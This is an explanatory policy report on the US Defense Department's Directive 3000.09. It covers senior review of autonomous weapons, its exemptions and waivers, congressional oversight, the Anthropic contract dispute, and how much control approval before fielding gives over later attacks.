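2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends a staffed installation or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, by attacking equipment, against an attack that leaves very little time or comes in overwhelming numbers?
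3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking equipment?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a radio jammer does?

If every answer is no, the weapon goes to senior review. A weapon that isn't approved there reaches the chart's last box, which reads "Do not develop or field the system."

The second exemption makes sense because a missile flying just above the waves may leave a ship's crew only seconds to react. If a sailor had to approve each shot, the ship could be sunk. The exemption also covers defences linked by a network, so the weapon need not be on the base it protects.

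The interceptor drone that a commander requested for the base beside the strait would probably be exempt from senior review, as long as operators could call it off after launch. If the radio link dropped as soon as the drone left its tube, nobody could intervene, so the weapon would no longer be operator-supervised and would need the review.

Exempt weapons depend more heavily on legal review and ordinary safety checks, which Hegseth meant to speed up with his counter-drone memorandum of September 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals so that operators can use a system while others finish the documentation. The exemption could apply both to a radio jammer on a remote airfield, where this approach is reasonable, and to a gun near a town, where it is more worrying.

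The third exemption is looser than the second because it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or large. As written, it would let an uncrewed patrol boat fire on any equipment that seemed to threaten it, as long as a supervisor could intervene. It is also unclear what counts as equipment. The directive uses the term "materiel", taken from the Department's dictionary, without specifying whether it includes a boat with people aboard. That would be a pressing legal question in a strait full of small crewed boats.

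The exemption for supervised weapons covers only defence, so supervision alone does not exempt a weapon from senior review. Suppose the Navy's armed drone searched the strait and attacked whatever its software classified as an armed boat, while a crew watched, ready to abort. The drone would still need senior review, because searching for boats to attack is not defence.

In practice, the service that wants the weapon usually has to answer these questions first. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the Department's purchasing rules require a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A service in a hurry might interpret an exemption broadly, but there would at least be a record that others could challenge.

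A combatant commander also needs specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. For example, using a base's defensive gun to hunt vehicles beyond the fence would require the senior officials' approval, even if the gun itself had not changed.

### When a modified weapon must go back

An approval covers the weapon that officials reviewed and new versions of it, unless they differ substantially in their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or the countermeasures they are likely to meet. A version that differs substantially in any of these needs both reviews again. An ordinary weapon that engineers make autonomous also needs both reviews, unless an exemption applies.

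The directive does not define how much of a difference counts as "substantially." A munition that officials approved for desert use presumably needs a new review before it is used in a city, but it is harder to say whether it needs one before it is used in a different desert with more farms.

### What the officials must verify

The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. All three officials in each review must approve the weapon, so any one of them can stop it. The directive sets no deadline for their decisions.

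| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Trials have shown that the weapon, its controls, the doctrine and the training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon is designed to keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask | No separate item |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
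| Safeguards | The design reduces the chance and the consequences of failure, tampering and cyberattack | The safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operator controls | Part of the design for human judgement | Trained operators can understand them, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
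| Doctrine and training | Part of the plan for using the weapon | Both are adequate, and operators and commanders use them to learn the weapon's limits |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Department's AI ethics principles and its responsible AI strategy | Use of the AI will be consistent with both |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

The first review mostly covers designs and plans, and the second covers results. This order is sensible because engineers can easily move an abort button while the weapon is still a drawing. But two items, the risk to bystanders and the limits of time and area, appear only in the first column. Officials ask about them when the weapon barely exists, and are not separately required to ask again once it does. They could raise both under testing or human judgement, and the general policy on time and area still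 applies. However, a program office could change the targeting software a good deal between the two reviews, so a direct question about bystanders would be worth adding to the second.

The list contains no numbers. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target, which is reasonable because a weapon that never fires is useless. But the officials must still decide whether one wrong target in a hundred is acceptable, or one in ten thousand, and the answer should differ between an empty sea and a fishing ground.

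If the munition starts to mistake tractors for missile launchers, the Army needs to correct it within days, and the requirement for quick reprogramming makes that possible. But quick reprogramming also makes it easy to change the weapon into something that the officials never reviewed.

The AI criteria may be the hardest to enforce. The ethics principles include the ability to trace how a system works and to switch it off if it misbehaves. The responsible AI strategy builds on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, and the Department's staff have treated these tenets as guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO asked officials on ten of the Department's more than 300 AI projects how they applied the tenets. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether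 anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment, although an autonomous weapon needs a monitoring system before it can pass the second review.

These answers suggest that the approvers can't assume that projects meet the criteria. They don't show that an autonomous weapon has passed review without meeting them, because not all ten projects were weapons and some were at an early stage. There is also little expert help available. The division that manages education on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

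### The working group advises

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the three officials at each review, who don't examine the software themselves. The under secretary for policy assigns its chair. Its members represent the under secretaries involved, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing and the Joint Staff. The Joint Staff sends people from its planning, communications and resources directorates and from the Chairman's legal office.

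The group has no vote. It helps the approvers consider the Department's various interests, and it advises services that ask. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes how the group tells services and agencies whether a weapon needs senior approval and points out problems that might come up in the review. A service need not consult the group, but not doing so would be risky because the same people will later brief the officials who decide.

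Much of the real examination probably happens at this stage. A tester on the group can tell a program manager in private that firing at parked trucks in daylight won't persuade anyone, and the manager can fix the test plan before submitting the formal request. If so, counting formal refusals would understate the influence of senior review, much as it did with the council's old reviews. Outsiders can't check this because officials have declined to discuss which weapons they have reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

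### The Vice Chairman's two roles

The officer who chairs the Joint Requirements Oversight Council therefore has a veto over certain autonomous weapons at both reviews. This is the closest connection between the council and the approval of new weapons, and it can lead people to think that the council approves them. All three under secretaries who take part in senior review also advise the council. The same four people could discuss the need for a munition at a council meeting and, a few years later, decide whether the Army may field it.

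But the council has no role in the second decision, the senior review. The directive names the Vice Chairman as an individual official. The vice chiefs of the services don't vote on the munition, and the Vice Chairman can approve or refuse it without their support. Even if the council had unanimously endorsed the Army's requirement, General Mahoney could still refuse the weapon because its operators could not reliably switch it off.

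With both roles, the Vice Chairman will know why the forces wanted the weapon and will notice if the Army asks to field something quite different. But the same officer may have ranked the problem near the top of the council's list and helped the resourcing board find money for this solution. Refusing the munition at the fielding review would then mean undoing some of that work. The two under secretaries can still refuse, but they may hesitate to overrule the group's only serving officer on a question about combat.

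The directive also requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to assess military requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including their key performance parameters. The 2026 reforms have complicated this duty. When the council still validated requirements, the Joint Staff could hold up the Navy's drone with a critical comment about a missing abort control.

The duty to assess requirements survives because assessing a requirement is different from validating it. The assessment keeps most of its force for joint requirements and urgent requests. For a service's own requirements it is now only advice, so a Vice Chairman who wants to insist on the abort control will have to wait for senior review, if the drone needs one.

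The directive also still refers to the old process. Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that engineers have put safeguards in place in accordance with several documents, including the JCIDS manual, which the Joint Staff replaced in January 2026. The other documents cover much of the same ground, so the outdated reference may not matter much in practice, but it suggests that nobody checked the two reforms against each other.

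### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define. Any of the four approving officials may request the waiver. A military service can't apply directly under this clause, so it must first persuade one of the four to make the request.

A waiver removes the two approvals and the checklists that go with them. The rest of the directive still applies. The service must design the weapon to allow human judgement, test it realistically, train its operators and have lawyers review it, and the people who use it must follow the law of war. But the service no longer has to show three senior officials that it has done its part, so much depends on its honesty and competence just when it has the least time for tests or paperwork.

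The council's approval of an urgent request would help someone seeking a waiver. The Vice Chairman might chair the meeting that approved a commander's request in May, then cite that approval as evidence of urgency when asking the Deputy Secretary for a waiver in June. The Deputy Secretary isn't disinterested either, because the manager responsible for fielding most of the Department's smaller drones reports to that office. None of this makes a waiver improper. It would be hard to defend making troops wait for three signatures if they were dying for lack of a weapon that had already passed its tests.

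### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reads this as a sign that the Department would reassess its earlier restraints. In February and March the Department took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring its models from fully autonomous weapons.

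The order restricts what a supplier can forbid. It doesn't approve any weapon, and a munition that ran on such a model would still need senior review. "Lawful" is also a lower standard than the directive's, because a weapon could comply with the law of war and still have controls that confuse its operators.

Hegseth's strategy also set up a body to remove obstacles to AI, apparently with authority to waive requirements that no statute imposes. No statute requires senior review, so read literally, the strategy would let the body waive it. It is unclear whether Hegseth intended this. The directive gives the waiver power to the Deputy Secretary, and a general instruction to remove obstacles seems a poor basis for overriding a specific rule about weapons. Hegseth could settle the question either way in one sentence, preferably in the revised directive. The body could not waive the law of war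 or the tests that Congress requires.

### When does formal development begin?

The first review must come before formal development. For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B. For all other programs, the directive defines it as beginning after the *preliminary design review*, a meeting at which engineers check that a basic design can meet its requirements. This meeting comes at the end of the phase in which companies mature the technology.

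That definition fits the faster routes poorly. A rapid fielding project starts with a proven design and may have no phase for maturing technology. The company may have held its preliminary design review years earlier, before the Army knew about the product. In an urgent purchase, development and fielding can be a few months apart, and in a software program, development continues throughout. The directive does not specify an equivalent point for any of these routes.

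A cautious program manager would ask for the first review before signing a development contract. Another could argue that the weapon arrived fully developed and needed only the second review. The text gives that argument some support, because it requires both reviews for a weapon that the Department will develop and then field. Skipping the first review may do little harm if the whole weapon is finished, but it does more if only the airframe is finished and the targeting software needs another year of work.

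The second review is harder to avoid because the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use through any purchasing route, including prototype projects. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count. If the Army left 200 autonomous prototypes with a unit in the Middle East in case fighting broke out, it would be fielding them, whatever the contract called them.

This will soon matter more. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, partly by bringing companies together with front-line units. The project's leaders wrote in a letter, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that the Department will use competitions, exercises and "combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in quantity. A weapon needs fielding approval before it is used in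 combat, but not before it is used in an exercise. A unit that has spent a month learning to use a promising munition in exercises may not realize that it needs permission from three officials in Washington before using it in combat.

### Four weapons on the flow chart

The table applies the 2023 text to four weapons, assuming that none has had senior approval except where stated.

| Weapon | Classification | Senior review? | What could change the answer |
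|---|---|---|---|
| A homing missile that a crew fires at boats it has picked out | Semi-autonomous | No | Firing it to find any boat of a certain type |
| A ship's close-in gun that shoots down missiles while sailors watch | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because it defends a crewed ship | Removing the sailors' ability to stop it, or using it against people |
| A loitering munition that circles over a valley and attacks any missile launcher it recognises | Autonomous | Yes, before formal development and before fielding | Limiting it to launchers that an operator has selected |
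| The same munition, already approved, after a software update | Autonomous | Only if the update takes it outside the approval | The size and purpose of the update |

The missile can attack a group of boats and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator chose that group. Under the directive, the group can be "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" but not a general class of target, such as every boat of one model. The crew could therefore select three boats it can see on a screen, but a missile that searches for any "fast boats with a gun on the bow" is autonomous. The hardware could be identical in both cases, so the classification depends on the crew's procedures, as in Tan's point about weapons that are semi-autonomous only by policy.

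The munition would need both reviews even if it also had a mode in which an operator picked each launcher. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous for this purpose, so the Army can't avoid review by promising that an operator will always pick the targets. Letting an operator abort the attack wouldn't exempt the munition either, for the same reason that the supervised drone over the strait isn't exempt.

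The update is the hardest case. If it only fixes a fault in the battery gauge, the old approval still covers the munition. If it adds supply trucks to the list of targets, the target set has changed substantially and the munition should go back for both reviews. Most updates will fall between these two. Suppose engineers retrain the software on 50,000 new pictures of the same launchers because the enemy has started to cover them with netting. The targets, the mission and the valley are the same, but the algorithm and the enemy's countermeasures have changed, and those are two of the five things on the directive's list.

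The Army could reasonably argue that the change is not substantial, since the munition is supposed to do the same job better. A tester might reply that software trained to detect launchers under netting may also falsely detect them under the tarpaulins of a village market. Either way, the directive requires appropriate testing of the update, with extra attention to whether it has weakened any safety feature. Unless the Army asks the working group, it alone decides whether to tell the three officials about the update. It will have to make that decision every month if the enemy changes the netting that often.

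## How has senior review worked in practice, and who can check it?

No weapon is publicly known to have passed senior review, failed it or received a waiver. The Department of Defense seems to have given only one public count, a count of zero in 2019. Officials have since declined to discuss particular weapons, even though the Department asked this year for $55 billion for the group that develops its autonomous weapons. Congress, unlike the public, has a legal right to much of the missing information.

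### The record since 2019

In 2019, more than six years after Directive 3000.09 was issued, a Department spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023), the news site that had obtained the statement, later pointed out that it could mean either that nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or that the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for every such weapon. The word "required" fits both explanations, because a weapon with a waiver no longer has to go through the review.

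For some years, the Congressional Research Service's primer on lethal autonomous weapons also stated that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. The November 2022 edition still had that sentence, but the March 2026 edition omits it and says only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons. The omission is weak evidence that a review has taken place, since the researchers may simply have removed a claim they could not check.

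Campaigners put the question to an official on 30 January 2023, five days after the Department reissued the directive. According to notes taken by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, the official would not comment on individual weapons but said that staff were "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to work out which ones needed review. The answer does not show how many weapons staff decided needed it.

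Officials' later statements are more general. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. That statement does not cover Phalanx, which autonomously selects and strikes targets without AI in the current sense. It also covers only the present. According to the targeting doctrine that Bloomberg had read, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A month later Tan had found no report that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no Department statement ruling it out.

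The number of reviews since 2019 is secret, as are the names of the weapons, the results, and the written records that officials must make when they decide that a weapon is exempt. No leak seems to have revealed this information.

### Why no review is known

Many weapons could choose their own targets but don't, because their makers and users have kept a human in charge of the choice. Tan gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets, and several can search for targets together under one operator. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to decide whether to attack each target the drone found. If forces will use a drone only in that way, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A service may have good military reasons for this arrangement, but it also avoids having to get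 approval from three senior officials twice.

The exemptions probably cover most of the autonomous weapons in service by 2019, which were largely supervised defences such as Phalanx. The exemptions and the preference for having humans select targets make it quite believable that no senior reviews took place in the directive's first six years. But the exemptions would not explain the absence of reviews if the Army had a munition that searched a valley for missile launchers.

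Such a munition might still be an experiment. Experiments need neither approval, so engineers can work on autonomous attack for a long time before anyone has to review it. Tan says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. But this explanation is only temporary, because a successful experiment eventually becomes a programme, and somebody must then request the review or find a reason not to.

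Secrecy is the hardest explanation to test, because a classified weapon could have passed both reviews in 2024 without leaving any public trace. The 2019 statement is some evidence against earlier secret reviews, but only if the spokesperson knew about classified programmes, which isn't certain. If the count is still zero, the Department could easily have reassured its critics by repeating the statement. Its silence since 2019 makes it a little more likely that some reviews have taken place, but officials may also not want to tell China that they have no such weapons.

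### Replicator and its successor

The Replicator programme seemed likely to produce many reviews at once. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger forces. The Associated Press report *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described immense technological and personnel challenges in developing and buying them.

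Hicks had approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and, as Deputy Secretary, could also waive senior review for a weapon urgently needed for Replicator. No evidence has emerged that Hicks did so, and the publicly known weapons may not have needed a waiver. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, was one of the first weapons the Department chose. According to Tan, earlier versions could keep chasing a selected target after losing their radio link, but an operator mostly flew them until the final dive. The Department also bought unarmed drones through Replicator, which the directive doesn't cover. In the programme's publicity, "autonomous" often referred to navigation rather than target selection.

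This fits the explanation that humans were still selecting the targets, but it is not conclusive because the Department kept some of Replicator's systems classified. The programme also missed its goal of thousands of systems by August 2025, so there were fewer weapons to review than Hicks had planned.

The Defense Autonomous Working Group (DAWG) then took over the work. It develops and buys drones, and is separate from the working group that advises on senior review. The administration asked for $55 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times its $225 million for 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). It will probably get much less, because most of the drone money was in a separate spending package that appears to have stalled. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports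 that Senate appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion for the group, which would still be more than 13 times its 2026 budget.

At a hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that the Department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat and lessons from the war with Iran. Michael is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. An official who thinks a rule is out of date can still apply it carefully, but may be inclined to approve weapons in doubtful cases.

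Some of those cases should arrive soon. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 1 October 2026 the acting Secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of several kinds of autonomous equipment by fiscal 2028. They include combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", meaning artillery, rockets and similar weapons. If any of this equipment will choose its own targets to attack, the Army needs both approvals within about two years. If the count were still zero then, caution would be a much less likely explanation, and someone should ask how the Army had interpreted the exemptions.

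### The critics and the officials' replies

Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School reviewed the new directive in early 2023 and called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. They objected that officials could waive the review, that key terms remained vague and that outsiders could not tell how the process worked. The directive was also only one department's internal policy, so it did not bind the CIA, for example, which has used armed drones. They wanted a national law and a treaty to ban weapons that by their nature choose targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people.

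The main complaint about vagueness concerns the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government had already called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations. That is a fair point when comparing a ship's gun that has seconds to fire with a munition that has an hour to search. But such a flexible standard makes it hard for anyone outside the Department to show that a weapon has failed to meet it.

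The two sides also disagreed about the new definition of an "unintended engagement", which the directive is meant to make less likely. The 2012 text covered force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target, but the 2023 text covers force "against" such people or objects and doesn't mention damage. Human Rights Watch feared that the change would exclude accidental harm, while an official told campaigners that the Department had meant to broaden the definition.

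Both seem to be right. If the Navy's drone attacks a fishing boat by mistake and misses, the new definition covers the attack, but the old one did not because the drone damaged nothing. If the drone hits the armed boat it was after and the explosion sets fire to a fishing boat alongside, the old definition covered the fire, but the new one arguably doesn't. The Department could have covered both cases by keeping the old words and adding the new ones.

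Officials had also deleted several references to "control". One explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement, and that it was cleaner to refer only to judgement. This explanation confirms the critics' point that the directive doesn't promise control.

Human Rights Watch also noticed that "sufficient confidence" appeared six times in the revised directive, often where the old text had told officials to "ensure" something. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, concluded from this and the new flow chart that the Department had given weapon designers a road map to approval. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, said the aim was a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic'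 future role* (2023). Clearer rules can help a service get its weapon approved and also help an outsider notice a missing step.

Early armed drones had arguably escaped proper review because they first flew unarmed, on surveillance. Human Rights Watch, though critical of the Department, accepted that the new rules on modified weapons could be said to address this.

Officials have not given a good reason for the secrecy around these reviews. Publishing the name and design of a reviewed weapon might help an enemy jam it, but a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal very little. The Department was willing to publish such a count in 2019.

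### What the Department must tell Congress

Since that review, Congress has passed three reporting rules in the annual defence acts. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's primer and, for the contents of a waiver notice, on AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The last column is an inference from the wording.

| Provision | What the Department must send | When | What could escape it |
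|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act, section 251 | Notice of any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days | A new interpretation of unchanged words |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1066 | A comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 | Weapons that the Department classes as semi-autonomous |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | Notice of any waiver under the directive, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last | Within 30 days | Exempt weapons, which need no waiver |

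The fiscal 2026 act also requires the annual report to cover legal reviews. The reports and notices go to the defence committees of Congress, and none appears to be public. The committees may therefore already know the number that outsiders have been trying to learn since 2019.

These rules make it harder to use waivers quietly, and the Institute for Law & AI counts the waiver rule among the notable provisions of the 2026 act. But the committees may learn of a waiver only after it is granted. If the Deputy Secretary waived review of a munition on 1 June, the notice could arrive as late as 1 July, and a unit might have used the munition by then. The committees could then ask questions, hold a hearing or try to cut off funding, but that might be too late to prevent an attack.

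A more serious weakness is that Congress tied the waiver rule to a directive that the Secretary can rewrite. If Hegseth dropped senior review, or widened the exemptions enough, the services would no longer need waivers, and Congress would get only one notice, about the change itself. The rule's wording might also not cover waivers issued under another authority. The body that Hegseth's AI strategy set up to remove obstacles is an obvious possible source of such waivers, if it has the power to waive senior review.

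The Senate may soon have a chance to ask about this in public. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth plans a four-star command to bring the services' drone efforts together, and that the Department intends to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The National Law Review's article notes that the commander would need Senate confirmation. Senators could ask the nominee on the record how many of the command's weapons have been through senior review, although the nominee might answer only in closed session.

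The Department probably won't wait for legislation. The leaders of Project Agincourt, who are preparing the command, wrote in their November memorandum that if Congress doesn't act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the Secretary may need to do so.

### What auditors can see

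GAO can examine work that journalists can't. Some of the ten AI projects in its October 2026 review identify targets automatically, and KJZZ reports that six of the ten teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. That isn't alarming in itself, because a team that found no risks in targeting software might not have looked carefully.

The Department's own oversight is more worrying. Officials had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI strategy by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because staff had other priorities, and it still had no charter. This council has no part in approving weapons, but the officials who approve them will find it harder to judge whether a weapon follows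 the strategy while nearly half of its tasks remain unfinished.

GAO has apparently never published an audit of senior review. It would be well suited to do one because its auditors can read classified files and publish totals without naming any weapon. A committee that wanted to know how often services claimed an exemption could ask GAO to examine the written records the directive calls for.

### The bill for 2027

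The Senate committee's defence bill would make senior review law. This would also fix the weakness in the waiver rule, because the Secretary could no longer abolish the review by signing a new directive. The bill's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a June bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

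According to Liang, the bill would add a requirement that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. It would also create a repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give Congress evidence about fielded weapons as well as a list of signatures. The bill would also forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

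The bill supports autonomous weapons and urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also make the director of operational testing responsible for seeing that the weapons work against an adapting enemy. But the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, and the new duty will not produce much testing if the office lacks the staff to do it.

The committee also took substantial parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. As introduced, the bill would let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal. This is useful because operators would probably notice before officials in Washington if a munition started to mistake tractors for launchers. The bill would also regularly test operators on identifying targets by hand, so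 that they could still fight if the software failed.

The House committee's version would instead require the Department to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Much of that software probably falls outside Directive 3000.09, so the two provisions would complement each other if negotiators kept both.

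Congress may not finish the two bills before they expire on 3 January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the parties disagree over total defence spending and possible new military action against Iran. After that date, Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig. The text would then have a good chance of returning, though the President could still veto it.

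### Can a supplier add a condition?

In July 2025, the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Department was using its model Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some uses. They wanted Anthropic to allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies, but not to allow use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

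Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and did not argue that they were always wrong. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons.

As of April, nobody had publicly reported that the Department was using Claude, or any model like it, inside an autonomous weapon. The Department also says its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, so Anthropic's condition might have barely restricted it at the time. The main disagreement was over who should set the limit. Some of the Department's critics sided with it on that question, including Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, who said in May that a private company should not decide the rules and that Congress should provide limits instead.

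President Trump responded on 27 February 2026 by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Department to bar defence contractors from working with the company and to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued on 9 March. A district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the government's measures. The Congressional Research Service says this refusal undid the injunction. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNet's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

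President Trump extended the policy to other suppliers in June. The White House memorandum that called for a new Directive 3000.09 also required agencies to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

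A supplier can therefore refuse to sell, but it can't add its own veto to senior review unless the Department agrees, and the Department now has orders not to agree. Refusing also withholds only the supplier's own product. The Department had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors, so it could ask them for a model to put in a weapon. Even if Hegseth had accepted the condition, Anthropic would have had trouble enforcing it, because it had to ask its customer what Claude was doing.

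Still, the company that trains a model often knows better than anyone how it fails, and the directive does not require senior review officials to consult it. They could ask for the company's test results before approving a weapon for fielding. This would help them assess Amodei's doubts about reliability without giving Anthropic a say in the decision.

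## How much control does approval before fielding give over what the weapon later does?

Approval before fielding gives officials considerable control over what kind of weapon the forces own, but much less over any particular attack. Suppose the Army's loitering munition, which circles over a valley and attacks missile launchers, has passed its tests, its legal review and both senior reviews. The approvers have settled which targets it may look for, how long it may search and how an operator switches it off. They can't know that three years later a farmer will cross the search area with a long steel pipe on a trailer. Unless a commander or an operator allows for the farmer that day, the software alone has to distinguish the trailer from a missile launcher.

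### What the American standard asks for

A Department of Defense directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". An under secretary in Washington therefore can't exercise that judgment for them in advance. But the directive doesn't require them to judge each target. A commander who sends a munition over a valley for forty minutes, knowing what kinds of target it attacks and having checked where the villages are, has exercised judgment over the use of force, even though the munition may then pick a launcher that nobody has seen. The Department decides whether that level of judgment was "appropriate", and it has deliberately kept the word flexible.

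So the standard does not require a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. Such a requirement would conflict with the same directive's process for approving autonomous weapons. Gregory Allen's 2022 CSIS paper, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, shows that senior officers have misunderstood this. It quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who believed that policy required a human in every decision to engage. A four-star general had said much the same about lethal force against people. Allen found no such rule in the directive or in any other Department policy, and the 2023 revision did not add one. The policy even exempted from senior review some defensive weapons that the colonel thought it prohibited.

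Congress has occasionally used stricter wording. A narrow human-in-the-loop rule in a 1980s law on defence against long-range ballistic missiles barred agencies from developing certain systems that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV. This describes current practice, which the Department could change without breaching the directive. Even now, the official's wording would allow decisions that are not "critical" to be made without a human in the loop.

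### Two views of where control has to be

Defenders of the American approach say that people control a weapon throughout its life. Engineers set its limits, testers look for its faults, trainers teach crews when to distrust it, and commanders decide where to send it. For example, if an engineer makes a munition stop searching after forty minutes, that limit prevents any later attack, however tired the operator is.

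The best argument for this view is that the last person in the sequence is often the worst placed to catch a mistake. A test team with six months can find out whether the software confuses launchers with snow-covered trucks, which an operator with ten seconds and a blurred image can't do. Someone also remains answerable, since the revised targeting doctrine, according to NDTV, makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

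A human decision to fire can add little when the training and equipment behind it have failed, as they had on the cruiser USS Gettysburg. In December 2024 its crew fired two missiles at two American jets that were returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). One missile hit, and the jet's crew ejected. The Navy's inquiry found the shootdown entirely avoidable, and rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had just come on duty and did not know that the ship's system for recognising friendly aircraft was malfunctioning.

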